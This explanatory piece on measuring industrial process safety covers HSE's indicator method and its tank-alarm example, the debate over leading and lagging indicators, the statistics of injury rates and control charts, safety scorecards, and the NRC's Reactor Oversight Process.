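For 2010, the year of the blowout, Transocean's formula gave a safety payout of 115%. The board's pay committee cut it to 67.4% because of the deaths, but the company still described 2010 as its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the chief executive apologised, and executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the 11 dead. The formula had worked as designed, since 11 deaths in one explosion barely change an injury rate based on millions of working hours.

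The CSB suggests the companies could have tracked kicks. A kick happens when fluid from the surrounding rock pushes into the well. It means the first barrier against a blowout has failed and the crew must act. Transocean recorded 71 kicks across its rigs in 2009, enough to show a trend. Deepwater Horizon itself had a well-control event six weeks before the blowout. The volume of fluid that enters during a kick also indicates how quickly the crew shut the well.

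The second barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can seal the well. Every week, the companies tested the parts they needed for daily drilling. These tests could not reveal faults in the emergency system, where one valve was miswired. A manager could have seen that 100% of the weekly tests were done on time and learned nothing about whether the preventer would work in an emergency.

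### From an accident scenario to an indicator

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), developed a method with the chemical industry for finding indicators that are closer to the danger. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254, divides it into six steps:

1. Appoint someone to lead the work, and involve the senior managers who will use the results.
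2. List the major accidents that could happen on the site and their immediate causes, such as corrosion or overfilling.
3. Identify the critical controls that should prevent each accident or limit its effects. Write down what each control should achieve, and choose a lagging indicator that shows when it hasn't.
4. Find the parts of each control that matter most. Choose a leading indicator for each, with a tolerance, which is the point at which senior managers must hear about a deviation.
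5. Collect the data and report them on a single sheet. Most sites already record much of what they need for other purposes.
6. Review the indicators and tolerances every few years, and whenever the plant or its staffing changes.

Starting from accidents makes it harder to choose a measure just because the data are convenient. The third step is probably the most important, because people often can't say exactly what a long-standing control is for. HSE suggests asking what would happen without it. For maintenance, the purpose might be to keep safety-critical equipment from breaking down because of worn parts.

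No site can measure every part of a control. HSE advises measuring the parts that staff must get right every time, those that tend to deteriorate, and those that staff do most often. One-off checks, such as whether a new procedure is clearly written, make poor indicators because their results rarely change.

The management team should set the tolerances, not the person who does the work. A tolerance of zero for overdue repairs means even one late repair goes to senior managers. A looser tolerance saves them time, but it means they have accepted some lateness in advance.

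Workers also need to see why an indicator matters. At a CSB hearing in 2012, a speaker on offshore safety in Norway argued that workers should intuitively recognise each indicator as important for preventing major accidents. Many workers have never seen a major accident, so they may not take care over data that have no obvious link to preventing one.

### A worked example: tank alarms

HSE applies its method to a chemical storage site with two groups of 80 tanks, filled mostly from ships at a nearby jetty. In one possible accident, a tank overfills and its contents escape and catch fire. A tank might overfill because the ship and shore crews misunderstand each other, someone sends the liquid to the wrong tank, or a gauge fails. Four controls protect against this: staff competence, operating procedures, communication, and instruments and alarms.

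The instruments and alarms should correctly show when conditions go outside safe limits. HSE considers four possible lagging indicators for them:

- instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or during testing
- tanks or road tankers that overfill because of such a failure
- tanks or road tankers with too much or too little pressure because of such a failure
- transfers at the wrong flow rate or pressure because of such a failure.

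It chooses the first, because it includes the causes of the other three and catches a broken alarm even if no tank has overfilled.

To keep working, the alarms must give correct readings and go off at the right level, and staff must test them and repair faults promptly. HSE chooses two leading indicators, the percentage of tests done on schedule and the percentage of repairs done on schedule. It does not measure the accuracy of readings or alarm levels separately, because the tests should already cover them.

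HSE gives no figures for the alarms, so this example uses invented ones to show how a manager would use the indicators. Suppose every tank has one high-level alarm, and technicians must test each alarm twice a year, with about 27 tests due each month. In March they do 25 of the 27 tests (93%), and two alarms fail. They also complete three of the four repairs due (75%). If the tolerance for both is 100%, senior managers hear about the late tests and the late repair, and someone investigates why the two alarms failed.

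Two failures in 25 tests is 8%. If the other alarms are in similar condition, about 13 of the 160 tanks have no working alarm, though two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The failures matter more than the late tests, and a manager who saw only the percentage of tests done would miss them.

The number of failures can also mislead on its own. If technicians did only ten tests in April, they would probably find fewer broken alarms, even if the alarms had got worse. The manager has to look at both numbers, or divide the failures by the number of tests.

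HSE identifies nine controls for the whole site, each with one lagging indicator and one or two leading ones. That makes 24 indicators, which is already a lot for a busy management team.

### Reading the two kinds of indicator together

HSE calls this pairing of a leading and a lagging indicator for each control "dual assurance". It discusses what to do when the two disagree, and the same reasoning extends to the cases where they agree:

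| Leading | Lagging | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The control is probably working | Keep checking, and make sure the tests cover what the control must do in an emergency |
| Good | Bad | Staff do the planned work, but it does not achieve the outcome | Redesign the control |
| Bad | Good | The indicator is too far from the control, or failures have not shown up yet | Catch up on the work first, then reconsider the indicator |
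| Bad | Bad | Staff are neglecting the control, and it is failing | Restore it at once, and consider stopping the operation until then |

When the leading result is bad and the lagging result is good, HSE thinks the company is probably measuring the wrong thing. For example, it may be tracking how many new staff have finished their induction, when safety depends on their skill at one particular task.

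This reading is risky if failures are rare or if staff find them only by testing. When technicians skip alarm tests, they also find fewer broken alarms, so the leading indicator gets worse while the lagging one improves. A manager who followed HSE's advice too literally might decide that the tests don't matter. It is safer to assume that the control is deteriorating until someone has checked.

Good results on both indicators can also mislead. Deepwater Horizon's weekly tests did not cover the emergency system, so they could have produced good figures on both even if that system was faulty.

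### Is the distinction between leading and lagging useful?

Hopkins argues that even the experts use the terms "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. The independent panel that reviewed BP's refineries after Texas City criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. But the problem with BP's injury rate was that it measured personal safety, not that it was lagging. The panel's own main proposal, a count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, was also a lagging indicator.

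He finds a similar problem in HSE's guide. In its maintenance example, the results of equipment tests are a leading indicator. In its alarm example, failures during testing count towards the lagging one. Hopkins compares three ways of classifying indicators that HSE uses in different places:

| What the site measures | HSE's formal definitions | Most of HSE's examples | Work done or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
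| Alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins thinks companies should focus less on the labels and more on how often an event happens. Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year, so the number of leaks was a good measure of how well the refinery managed process safety. A smaller site might have none for years and would need to count something earlier in the sequence leading to an accident, such as failed tests or overdue repairs. He advises going only as far back as necessary to find events common enough to count, because failures of controls in use are the closest to a real accident. If a mining industry doubled its safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

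*Safety Science* published replies to his paper from researchers and practitioners in the same issue. John Wreathall titled his "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!" Others wanted to keep the distinction but disagreed about what it meant. Urban Kjellén proposed calling an indicator "leading" only if it changes before the level of risk does. By this standard, a cut in the number of alarm technicians would be a leading indicator, but a failed alarm test would not, because the tank is already unprotected. Johnny Dyreborg emphasised cause and effect, because a company needs to know whether the work it measures leads to the outcomes it wants.

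Hopkins is right that the labels "leading" and "lagging" are used inconsistently, but dual assurance works only if managers can distinguish the work done to maintain a control from the results of that work. They can do this without deciding whether a failed test is a leading or a lagging indicator, as long as the site tracks tests done, tests failed and failures in use.

Managers also need indicators that they can influence. A personnel manager can do little about gas leaks but can keep safety-critical jobs filled. Hopkins would put such goals into senior managers' performance agreements, even if they are hard to quantify. He is more cautious about paying people for the amount of safety work they do, because they could, for example, shorten a training course to get more staff through it. Paying people for fewer failures gives them a reason not to report failures.

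### Indicators in oil, aviation and construction

HSE's method gives each site its own indicators, which makes it hard to compare companies. After Texas City, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to develop a common standard. The institute published it in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754). It has four tiers, which can be illustrated with the petrol site from earlier sections:

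- **Tier 1:** a loss of containment with the most serious consequences, such as a tank that overfills and causes a fatal fire.
- **Tier 2:** a less serious loss of containment, such as a smaller spill that hurts nobody.
- **Tier 3:** a challenge to a safety system, such as a rising level that triggers the automatic shut-off valve.
- **Tier 4:** the performance of controls and management systems, such as the share of alarm tests done on time.

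Tier 1 and 2 indicators are similar enough across the industry to compare companies, but the events they count are infrequent. Tiers 3 and 4 provide more data, though each company usually has to define its own measures. Kicks are an exception because they are a Tier 3 event that every offshore driller can count.

A Tier 3 event, such as the shut-off valve closing, means that everything meant to keep the level down before that point has failed. A manager may misread it as a success because the valve prevented a spill. If the valve closes every week, the site is relying on its last defence far too often.

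The Norwegian oil company Statoil had already developed another set of categories in 2001. Unlike API RP 754, it included threats, such as bad weather, nearby ships or an unusual number of contractors on board, which can make an accident more likely even when every control is in good condition. Statoil also separated measures that change slowly, such as audit results, from those that managers can follow in real time. Results from an audit done every two years are little help to a crew deciding whether to start a job that day.

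Aviation relies more on statistical alerts. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, asks airlines and other operators to choose safety performance indicators and set targets for them. Its *Safety Management Manual* also describes how to calculate alert levels from the average and standard deviation of an earlier period. An operator investigates if one result is more than three standard deviations above the average, two in a row are more than two standard deviations above, or three in a row are more than one above.

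For example, an airline might count unstable approaches, in which an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up shortly before landing. If last year's monthly average was 12 per 1,000 landings, with a standard deviation of 2, the airline would investigate after one month above 18, two in a row above 16, or three in a row above 14.

HSE's tolerances depend on what managers will accept, whereas ICAO's alert levels are calculated from past results. The calculation makes it harder to ignore a sudden change or overreact to a small one. However, an airline that has always had too many unstable approaches won't get an alert, and one with erratic results gets a higher threshold because its standard deviation is larger. Airlines therefore need a target or a fixed limit as well.

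High-energy control assessments start with what could kill a worker today. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and US electricity companies developed them for work such as construction and power-line repair. An observer visits a job and lists the hazards with enough energy to kill or seriously injure someone, such as a suspended load, a deep trench or a live cable. For each one, she checks whether there is a direct control, meaning one that targets the hazard and still protects people if someone makes a mistake. A trench support counts, but a warning sign or a training course does not. The score is:

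score = hazards with a direct control / all high-energy hazards observed

If she finds 20 such hazards and 15 have direct controls, the score is 75%. The other five need attention even if nobody has been hurt. This score is a better guide to the risk of death than the recordable injury rate, which counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a crushed leg.

These assessments mostly concern dangers to individual workers, so they can't replace process safety indicators. An observer can see an unsupported trench, but finding a miswired valve on the seabed requires testing it under the conditions in which people will need it.

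## Reading rates when events are rare

In the tank example, two of 25 alarms failed their tests, which suggested that about 13 of the site's 160 tanks had no working alarm. With so few failures, the true number could be from about 4 to 40. If four alarms or none fail the test next month, the manager has to decide whether the alarms have changed or the difference is due to chance.

The recordable injury rate, which is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, has the same problem, although companies often report it to two decimal places. A company with three recordable injuries in 350,000 hours has a rate of 1.71. One more injury would have raised it to 2.29.

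### Why the counts jump around

Every hour of work carries a tiny chance of injury. If the chance is the same in each hour, and one injury doesn't make another more likely, the number of injuries in a period follows a Poisson distribution. When the long-run average for the period is λ, the probability of exactly N injuries is:

P(N) = λ^N × e^(−λ) / N!

A company that averages one injury per 200,000 hours has a 37% chance of no injuries in any period of that length, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. Its rate will move between 0, 1, 2 and 3 even if its safety never changes.

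The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average. For a company that expects one injury, the standard deviation is 1, or 100% of the average, while for a company that expects 100 injuries it is 10, or 10% of the average. A reliable rate therefore requires many events, and a longer period helps only because it contains more of them.

Real injuries don't quite meet these assumptions. The Texas City explosion injured 180 people at once, and some shifts are more dangerous than others. Clustering makes counts vary more than the formula predicts, so the calculations below, if anything, overstate what a company can learn from its figures. Counting accidents instead of injured people removes some of the clustering.

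### The case against the recordable injury rate

The best-known attack on the rate came from the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a partnership between companies and academics based at the University of Colorado. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, argued that companies should report a range instead of a single number. They use the Wilson interval, which for rare events simplifies to:

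x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x + 0.96)

Here x is the number of injuries. Dividing both ends by the hours worked, in units of 200,000, gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate. One injury in 200,000 hours gives an interval of 0.18 to 5.66. If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the interval becomes 0.55 to 7.29. The observed rate has doubled, but this is almost no evidence that the underlying rate has changed, because if three injuries fall at random into two equal periods, the later period will get at least two of them half the time.

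Hallowell and colleagues also describe 0.18 to 5.66 as the range of results that the company's safety system would produce, so that anything below 0.18 would be unusually low. This is a mistake, because the interval covers plausible values of the underlying rate, not of the next period's result. If the true rate is 1, the company will report a rate of zero 37% of the time.

They also calculated how many hours a company needs for a given precision:

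| Observed rate | Within ±0.05 | Within ±0.125 | Within ±0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 million | 11 million | 3.2 million |
| 1.0 | 308 million | 49 million | 12 million |
| 2.0 | 615 million | 98 million | 25 million |

A company needs about 308 million hours of work, or a year's work by about 150,000 people, to justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place. To justify a second decimal place, it needs a hundred times as many, about 30 billion hours.

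The researchers then analysed real records from ten construction organisations, covering monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. For each organisation, they fitted several statistical models to the injury rate, kept the best one, and tested how well it predicted data they had not used to fit it. They concluded that the rate is "96-98% random", and that a company needs at least 100 months of data before its past rate is a reasonable guide to its future one. They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

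"Random" in this finding means that monthly ups and downs carry little information, as the Poisson formula would predict. If a company's underlying injury rate were constant, its monthly figures would be 100% random, because all the variation would be luck. The underlying rate would still be real, and might be twice that of a competitor.

The finding on deaths is harder to assess. Hallowell and colleagues say that their data covered 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right. Over 15 years, that would take about 109 million full-time workers, roughly as many as all of US private industry employs, judging by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (2026) injury figures for 2024. A later analysis by the same alliance, reported by Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025) in *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*, covered 2.43 billion hours from 29 companies over seven years, so Hallowell and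 colleagues probably meant billions too. Ten companies with a few billion hours between them would have had few deaths to analyse, perhaps too few to reveal a modest link. Hallowell and colleagues give neither the number of deaths nor a margin of error.

Many companies still use the recordable injury rate. Of the 72 companies the alliance surveyed in 2025, 24 tied some pay to safety figures, and 21 of those used this rate.

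### Comparing two companies

Hallowell and colleagues compare two imaginary companies and conclude that their injury records are statistically indistinguishable. Company B had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 (interval 0.69 to 2.95), and company C had 24 in 6,000,000 hours, a rate of 0.8 (interval 0.54 to 1.19). The researchers say that C's range fits entirely within B's. A client who compared only the rates when choosing a contractor might think C nearly twice as safe.

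C's range doesn't quite fit because it starts lower. Overlap is not a proper test anyway, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is too large to attribute to chance.

A proper test starts by assuming that both companies have the same underlying rate. Each of the 31 injuries would then have had a 14% chance of happening at B, because B accounts for 14% of the hours (980,000 / 6,980,000). B would have 4.4 of them on average. The binomial distribution gives a 13% chance that B would have 7 or more, or about 27% after doubling to allow for a difference in either direction. Analysts usually want this figure below 5% before they rule out luck, so the researchers' conclusion was right.

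B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about three quarters of C's to four times C's, so the client can't tell from these numbers whether the companies are equally safe.

Suppose B had been as large as C with its rate unchanged, so that it had 42 injuries in 6,000,000 hours. The intervals for B and C would still overlap, at 1.04 to 1.89 and 0.54 to 1.19, but the test would give about 4%. Six million hours is a year's work for roughly 3,000 people. Hallowell and colleagues therefore go too far when they call comparisons between companies invalid in nearly every practical circumstance. Large companies can detect large differences in a year or two, though not precisely enough to justify the decimal places in their reported rates.

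### When nothing has happened

A site with no major accidents has a rate of zero, but its risk is not zero. If accidents happen at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−r × n). This falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So after n years without an accident, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

r = 3 / n

Thirty site-years without a major accident, whether from one site over thirty years or ten similar sites over three, are compatible with one major accident per site every decade. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100 per site per year, a company needs 300 such site-years. To rule out 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000, and the sites and their equipment would have to stay much the same throughout.

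The bound is more useful for things people do often. The USS Enterprise had 250,000 arrested landings with no recorded loss of an aircraft from a wrong setting, so the risk was probably below 3 in 250,000, or about 1 in 83,000 landings. This is strong evidence about that kind of failure, but it isn't evidence about the risk of running aground.

### How long an improvement takes to show

Suppose a new training programme really does halve a company's injury rate, and the company compares equal periods before and after it. Two thirds of all the injuries should then fall in the earlier period, instead of half. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, the company needs a total of:

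(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3))² / (2/3 − 1/2)² ≈ 68 injuries

About 45 of these would come before the change and 23 after it. Company B, with seven injuries a year, would need six and a half years of data on each side of the change. By then it would probably have changed its managers, its equipment and much of its work, so nobody could attribute the result to the programme.

A company can detect a change in rate much sooner when the events are more frequent. Transocean had 71 kicks in 2009, so it could have detected a halving with less than eight months of data on each side of the change. Texas City had 607 leaks in 2004, so less than a month on each side would have been enough. This is the statistical case for Hopkins's advice to find events common enough to count.

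Companies can also pool their data. In 2020 the alliance advised against using the injury rate to judge safety programmes, but by 2025 it had enough data to try. Oguz Erkal and colleagues compared companies that had adopted the Energy Wheel, an aid for spotting hazards, with others that had not. The 27 companies had worked 2.87 billion hours in total, and adopters' injury rates fell by about 43% relative to their earlier average. In a similar comparison, rates rose by about 30% at companies that had started to move away from the injury rate as a measure. The researchers think this rise probably came from fuller reporting rather than more injuries. Pooling makes chance a less likely explanation for a change in the rate, but the cause could still be a change in either the work or the reporting.

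### Control charts

Most managers can't wait six years or pool data with 26 other companies. They need a rule for deciding when this month's figure deserves attention, and a control chart provides one. Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, devised these charts in the 1920s to monitor factory production. The manager plots each month's count, draws a line at the long-run average, and adds limits three standard deviations either side:

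limits = average ± 3 × √average

When hours worked vary from month to month, the control limits for a rate are r ± 3 × √(r / h), where r is the average rate and h is that month's hours divided by 200,000. ICAO's alert levels for airlines work on the same principle but use the standard deviation of past results.

Company C averages two injuries a month, so its upper limit is 2 + 3 × √2, or 6.2. Five injuries in a month is within the limits, though it would alarm most boards. Seven would justify looking for something that has changed. If the underlying rate stays the same, the chart will give a false alarm about once in 18 years.

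A chart that gives so few false alarms is slow to show real changes. If C's true rate doubled to four injuries a month, the chart would take nine months on average to show it. The lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no injuries would not count as evidence of improvement. Managers can add a rule for runs, such as eight months in a row below the average, to catch smaller changes.

When an event happens only once every year or two, monthly counts are nearly all zeros, so it is better to plot the time between events. If a site has a serious leak every 500 days on average and that rate has not changed, there is a 5% chance the next leak comes within 26 days and a 5% chance it takes more than 1,500. Two leaks within a month should therefore worry the manager, but two years without one would not be unusual.

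Like ICAO's alert levels, a control chart can't reveal a rate that has always been too high. Using one is also no reason to ignore individual events. If a valve fails in a way that could have destroyed the site, someone has to find out why, even if it was the only failure that year.

### When injuries do predict deaths

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American safety researcher, reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small injuries would also prevent deaths. Hallowell and colleagues found no support for this, but researchers at a US government institute found support in the injury records that American mines have to file with their regulator.

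In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They asked whether a mine's injuries in one year predicted a fatal accident in the next, counting each accident once regardless of how many people it killed. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries had 17 times the odds of a fatal accident the following year compared with mines that lost none. Much of this difference was due to size, because large mines have more of every kind of accident. After they adjusted for hours worked, the odds were still 2.7 times as high.

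*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), a later study of 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, found smaller effects for single events. Each extra injury that needed medical treatment but no time off raised the odds of a fatal accident the next year by 4%, each near miss by 3%, and each injury with lost or restricted days by 2%. Permanently disabling injuries had no clear effect. In the earlier study, by contrast, disabling injuries predicted deaths after adjustment, but milder ones did not. Only near misses predicted deaths in both studies, though the two share seven years of data.

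These near misses were dangerous events, such as roof falls and hoist failures, that mines must report even if nobody is hurt. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, found that 73% of them were roof falls. The adjusted models also took account of hours but not of the type of mine, so some of the predictive power may come from differences an inspector would already know about, such as that between a coal mine and a gravel pit.

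The results conflict less than they seem to. The mining researchers had data on thousands of sites and hundreds of fatal accidents, so they could detect small differences in risk between mines. Hallowell and colleagues studied month-to-month changes in ten organisations. When Yorio and Moore used monthly data, they too found no effect for any kind of injury.

Other evidence is mixed. CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* reports a correlation of about −0.45 between construction death rates and reported injury rates among US states, perhaps partly because some states record fewer of their injuries. In *Take with a large pinch of salt*, Cooper thinks there is strong evidence on both sides and the question remains open.

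The mining results also mostly concern a different kind of accident from a refinery explosion. About 87% of the deaths were in accidents that killed one person, and the leading causes were haulage vehicles and machinery. Injuries may well predict such deaths without predicting explosions. Yorio and colleagues cite a study of 23,000 serious incidents which found that minor events can be informative about severe ones only when both involve the same type of hazard.

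A mining regulator can therefore use lost days to help decide which of several thousand mines to inspect first, because its choices only have to be better than chance. A manager learns much less from the lost days at a single mine. There were only 413 fatal accidents in the twelve years of the later study, so even a mine with nearly three times the usual odds of one will very probably have no deaths next year, whether or not anyone fixes its safety problems.

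## Combining the measures into a scorecard that triggers action

The chemical site in HSE's guide has 24 indicators for its nine critical controls. With a staff survey, a count of spills and a list of overdue repairs as well, its managers have more figures than they can discuss in a monthly meeting. They have to decide which to put on a single page, whether to merge them into one score, and what they will do when a result is bad.

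### The balanced scorecard

Many safety scorecards draw on the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992 for companies that judged themselves mainly by their finances. Profit is a lagging indicator, so a company can raise this year's profit by cutting training and neglecting its customers, and the damage may not show until later. Kaplan and Norton therefore wanted managers to look at four groups of measures, or perspectives: financial performance, customer relations, internal business processes, and learning and growth (Mearns and Håvold, *Occupational Health and Safety and the Balanced Scorecard*).

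Kaplan and Norton later added a strategy map, which links the perspectives with arrows from cause to effect. A petrol company might assume that better-trained technicians (learning) repair faulty alarms sooner (internal processes), that quicker repairs mean fewer cancelled deliveries (customers), and that reliable deliveries raise profits (financial). Drawing the map can show managers that they aren't measuring one of the steps. But each arrow is an assumption that needs to be checked. If training improves but repairs take as long as before, the obstacle may be a shortage of spare parts.

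### Safety versions

Mohamed (2003), in *Scorecard Approach to Benchmarking Organizational Safety Culture in Construction*, replaced the financial perspective with a management one and kept versions of the other three (operational, customer and learning). A construction company would translate its safety policy into goals for each perspective, then choose measures for each goal. The paper proposed this approach and gave only a brief account of work in progress.

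Mearns and Håvold kept the original four perspectives and tried to fill them with data from 13 offshore oil and gas installations, each run by a different company. They had trouble with two. For the customer perspective, they used a safety climate survey, treating the workforce as the customer, but some managers thought the customer was their own senior management, and contractors thought it was the oil company that hired them. For the financial perspective, only three companies could say what their accidents had cost. Their figures ranged from £2,476 to £10,769 per person on board, and one company had left out all costs related to people. Spending on safety was just as hard to establish because a new valve, for example, may serve both safety and production.

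The researchers also found that installations that scored better on a questionnaire about safety management had fewer lost-time injuries in both 1998 and 1999. However, in 1998 those with stronger management commitment had more dangerous occurrences, such as gas releases, perhaps because managers were reacting to releases the year before. With 13 installations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers examined many correlations, so some of their results may be due to chance.

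In the winter of 2001–2002, researchers interviewed senior safety managers at six oil and gas companies. Five of the companies used a balanced scorecard or something like it, but most were at an early stage and had few results to show. One manager had found that recordable incidents went up as audits increased, and worried that a scorecard could produce many meaningless measurements.

A later study, *Designing a map for measuring and managing safety performance*, applied the strategy map to safety. Researchers interviewed groups of safety and quality specialists at four large Finnish companies and kept every factor that came up in at least two of them. The map has 42 factors under seven headings: management, leadership, structure, processes, culture, individual behaviour and performance. The researchers tested it by asking specialists at three more companies whether it seemed right. Its arrows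 therefore summarise what specialists believe, which is useful for spotting gaps but isn't evidence that one factor causes another.

None of these works compares accidents at companies with and without a scorecard. The main argument for scorecards is that managers who see several kinds of measure together are less likely to be misled by one of them, as BP's managers were by its injury rate.

Managers may not use every measure on a scorecard. In an experiment published in 2000, the accounting researchers Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio asked business students to rate the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Each division's scorecard had some measures common to both divisions and some unique to that division. The common measures affected the students' ratings, but the unique ones had no detectable effect. If boards behave like these students, they will compare sites by the injury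 rate, which every site reports, and neglect the alarm tests that matter at only one site.

### Scales, weights and thresholds

Alarm failures come as a percentage, survey answers on a seven-point scale and spills as a count. Anyone who wants a single score has to put them on the same scale first. A common method is to choose a worst and a best value for each measure and see where the result falls between them:

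score = 100 × (result − worst) / (best − worst)

In the tank example, 8% of the alarms failed their tests. If managers decide that a 0% failure rate earns 100 points and 10% earns none, the alarms score 20. If they set the zero score at 40% instead, the same alarms score 80. The failure rate that scores zero should be based on the danger. For example, if managers would stop filling tanks once one alarm in ten was broken, 10% is a sensible rate to choose.

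The alarms' score is also imprecise. It is based on only two failures in 25 tests, so the true score could be anywhere from 0 to 75.

Percentages can look comparable when they aren't. If training is at 95%, a few people have to catch up, whereas 95% for working alarms means that 8 of the site's 160 tanks have no working alarm.

Weights determine how much each measure counts towards a total, and so how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, ten points gained on training offset ten points lost on alarms, and managers should ask whether they would accept that trade. At one of the oil companies that Mearns and Håvold studied, health, safety and environment made up 18% of the business scorecard. If the company simply added up its weighted results, it could have scored 82 out of 100 with zero for health, safety and environment.

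Overlapping measures get more weight in a scorecard than anyone intended. The nine climate scores in the US nuclear survey rose and fell together, so including all nine would count staff opinion nearly nine times.

When a score has a threshold for action, people argue about results close to it. US nuclear plants have to report unplanned changes in power of more than 20%. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, power fell suddenly by just under 20%, and operators then held it between about 78% and 82%. The industry asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to agree that the later drift didn't count, according to the NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026). Agreeing in advance on a written definition of what counts prevents some of these disputes.

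### Whether a good result can offset a bad one

Suppose a site has five critical controls and needs an average score of 75 to pass. Four of the controls score 95 and the fifth, the alarms, scores 20. The average is (4 × 95 + 20) / 5 = 80, so the site passes even though its alarms are in very poor condition.

Giving the alarms more weight doesn't solve this. The site would fail if the alarms had more than about 27% of the weight, but managers can't know in advance which control will deteriorate. They can't give all five controls more than 27% either, because the weights have to add up to 100%.

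The geometric mean penalises low scores more heavily. It multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

For the five controls this is about 70, so the site fails. But a long list of good scores can still hide a bad one. If the site had nine controls, as HSE's does, and eight of them scored 95, it would pass:

| Method | Four controls at 95, one at 20 | Eight controls at 95, one at 20 |
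|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 (pass) | 87 (pass) |
| Geometric mean | 70 (fail) | 80 (pass) |
| Minimum | 20 (fail) | 20 (fail) |

The minimum does not depend on the number of controls, and managers can see from it which one to repair. This makes it the best of the three when the failure of a single control could allow a major accident. However, a site where all five controls score 20 gets the same result as a site where only one does. And when several scores come from small samples, the lowest may be low only by chance.

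Managers can show each control's score separately and require action when any score is below the limit, whatever the others are. This is probably better than calculating a total. One of the oil companies did use a total. It gave managers points for leading indicators, such as audits and reporting, and took points away for injuries and dangerous occurrences, so enough audits could make up for a gas release. Some people exceeded their targets, and the company wasn't sure why.

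### What a result obliges people to do

A scorecard works only if someone has to act on a bad score. Until 2000, low scores in the NRC's Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance could put a nuclear plant on a Watch List. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says in *Reactor Oversight Process* that the old system provided for little more than observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

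For each bad result, a scorecard should specify who acts, by when, what has to stop in the meantime, and who decides that the problem is over. At the tank site, the manager might have to explain any score below 75 to her director within a week. If the alarms scored below 50, the site would stop filling any tank whose alarm hadn't passed a test in the past month, and would start again only when someone from outside the operations team had watched the alarm pass. Managers should agree on these rules before they see any results, because once a ship is waiting at the jetty, they will have a reason to make an exception.

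### The US Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC replaced its old ratings in 2000 because people saw them as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency, according to its staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The new system, the Reactor Oversight Process, has no total score. It covers seven areas: events that could upset the reactor, emergency systems, the barriers that contain radioactive material, emergency planning, radiation doses to workers, radiation releases to the public, and security.

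The information comes from two sources. Companies report performance indicators every quarter, such as the rate of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors report findings, which are problems they identified at the plant. Each indicator and finding has a colour: green for very low importance to safety, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. In 2025 NRC staff still described white as "low to moderate" and yellow as "substantial".

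The colours determine which of five columns a plant is in, and each column has a prescribed response. This table follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual in force since May 2026:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the company identified itself | Standard inspections; the company fixes its own problems |
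| 2 | One or more other white results | The company analyses the causes, and the NRC does an extra inspection |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader inspection; the company examines whether its safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | A still larger inspection, an outside assessment of safety culture, an improvement plan and normally a meeting with the NRC's commissioners |
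| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the company can or will operate safely | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |

No number of green results can offset a red one. A company also can't avoid extra oversight by waiting for a bad quarter to pass. If a white indicator returns to green before the plant has passed its extra inspection, the NRC opens a white finding in its place. A plant in column 4 stays there until it has kept the commitments it made to the NRC, even if it no longer has any bad results.

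The rules still leave room for judgement. Column 5 depends on the NRC's confidence in the company rather than on a count. Officials can also depart from the prescribed responses, but the agency's top manager must approve this and inform the commissioners.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Until 2026, three white results in the same area put a plant in column 3. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memo dated 26 January, the NRC's commissioners approved ending this rule, so that a plant with ten white results stays in column 2. They also decided to stop counting white findings towards the column when the company identified the problem itself, though inspectors still check that it has been fixed.

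The second change gives companies a reason to look for their own faults. The first is harder to defend. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), staff argued that no plant had reached column 3 by accumulating white results since 2015. But if no plant had triggered the rule in ten years, removing it saves little work. Staff acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might now stay in column 2 longer than it should, and that it would miss the column 3 inspection of whether its safety culture was to blame.

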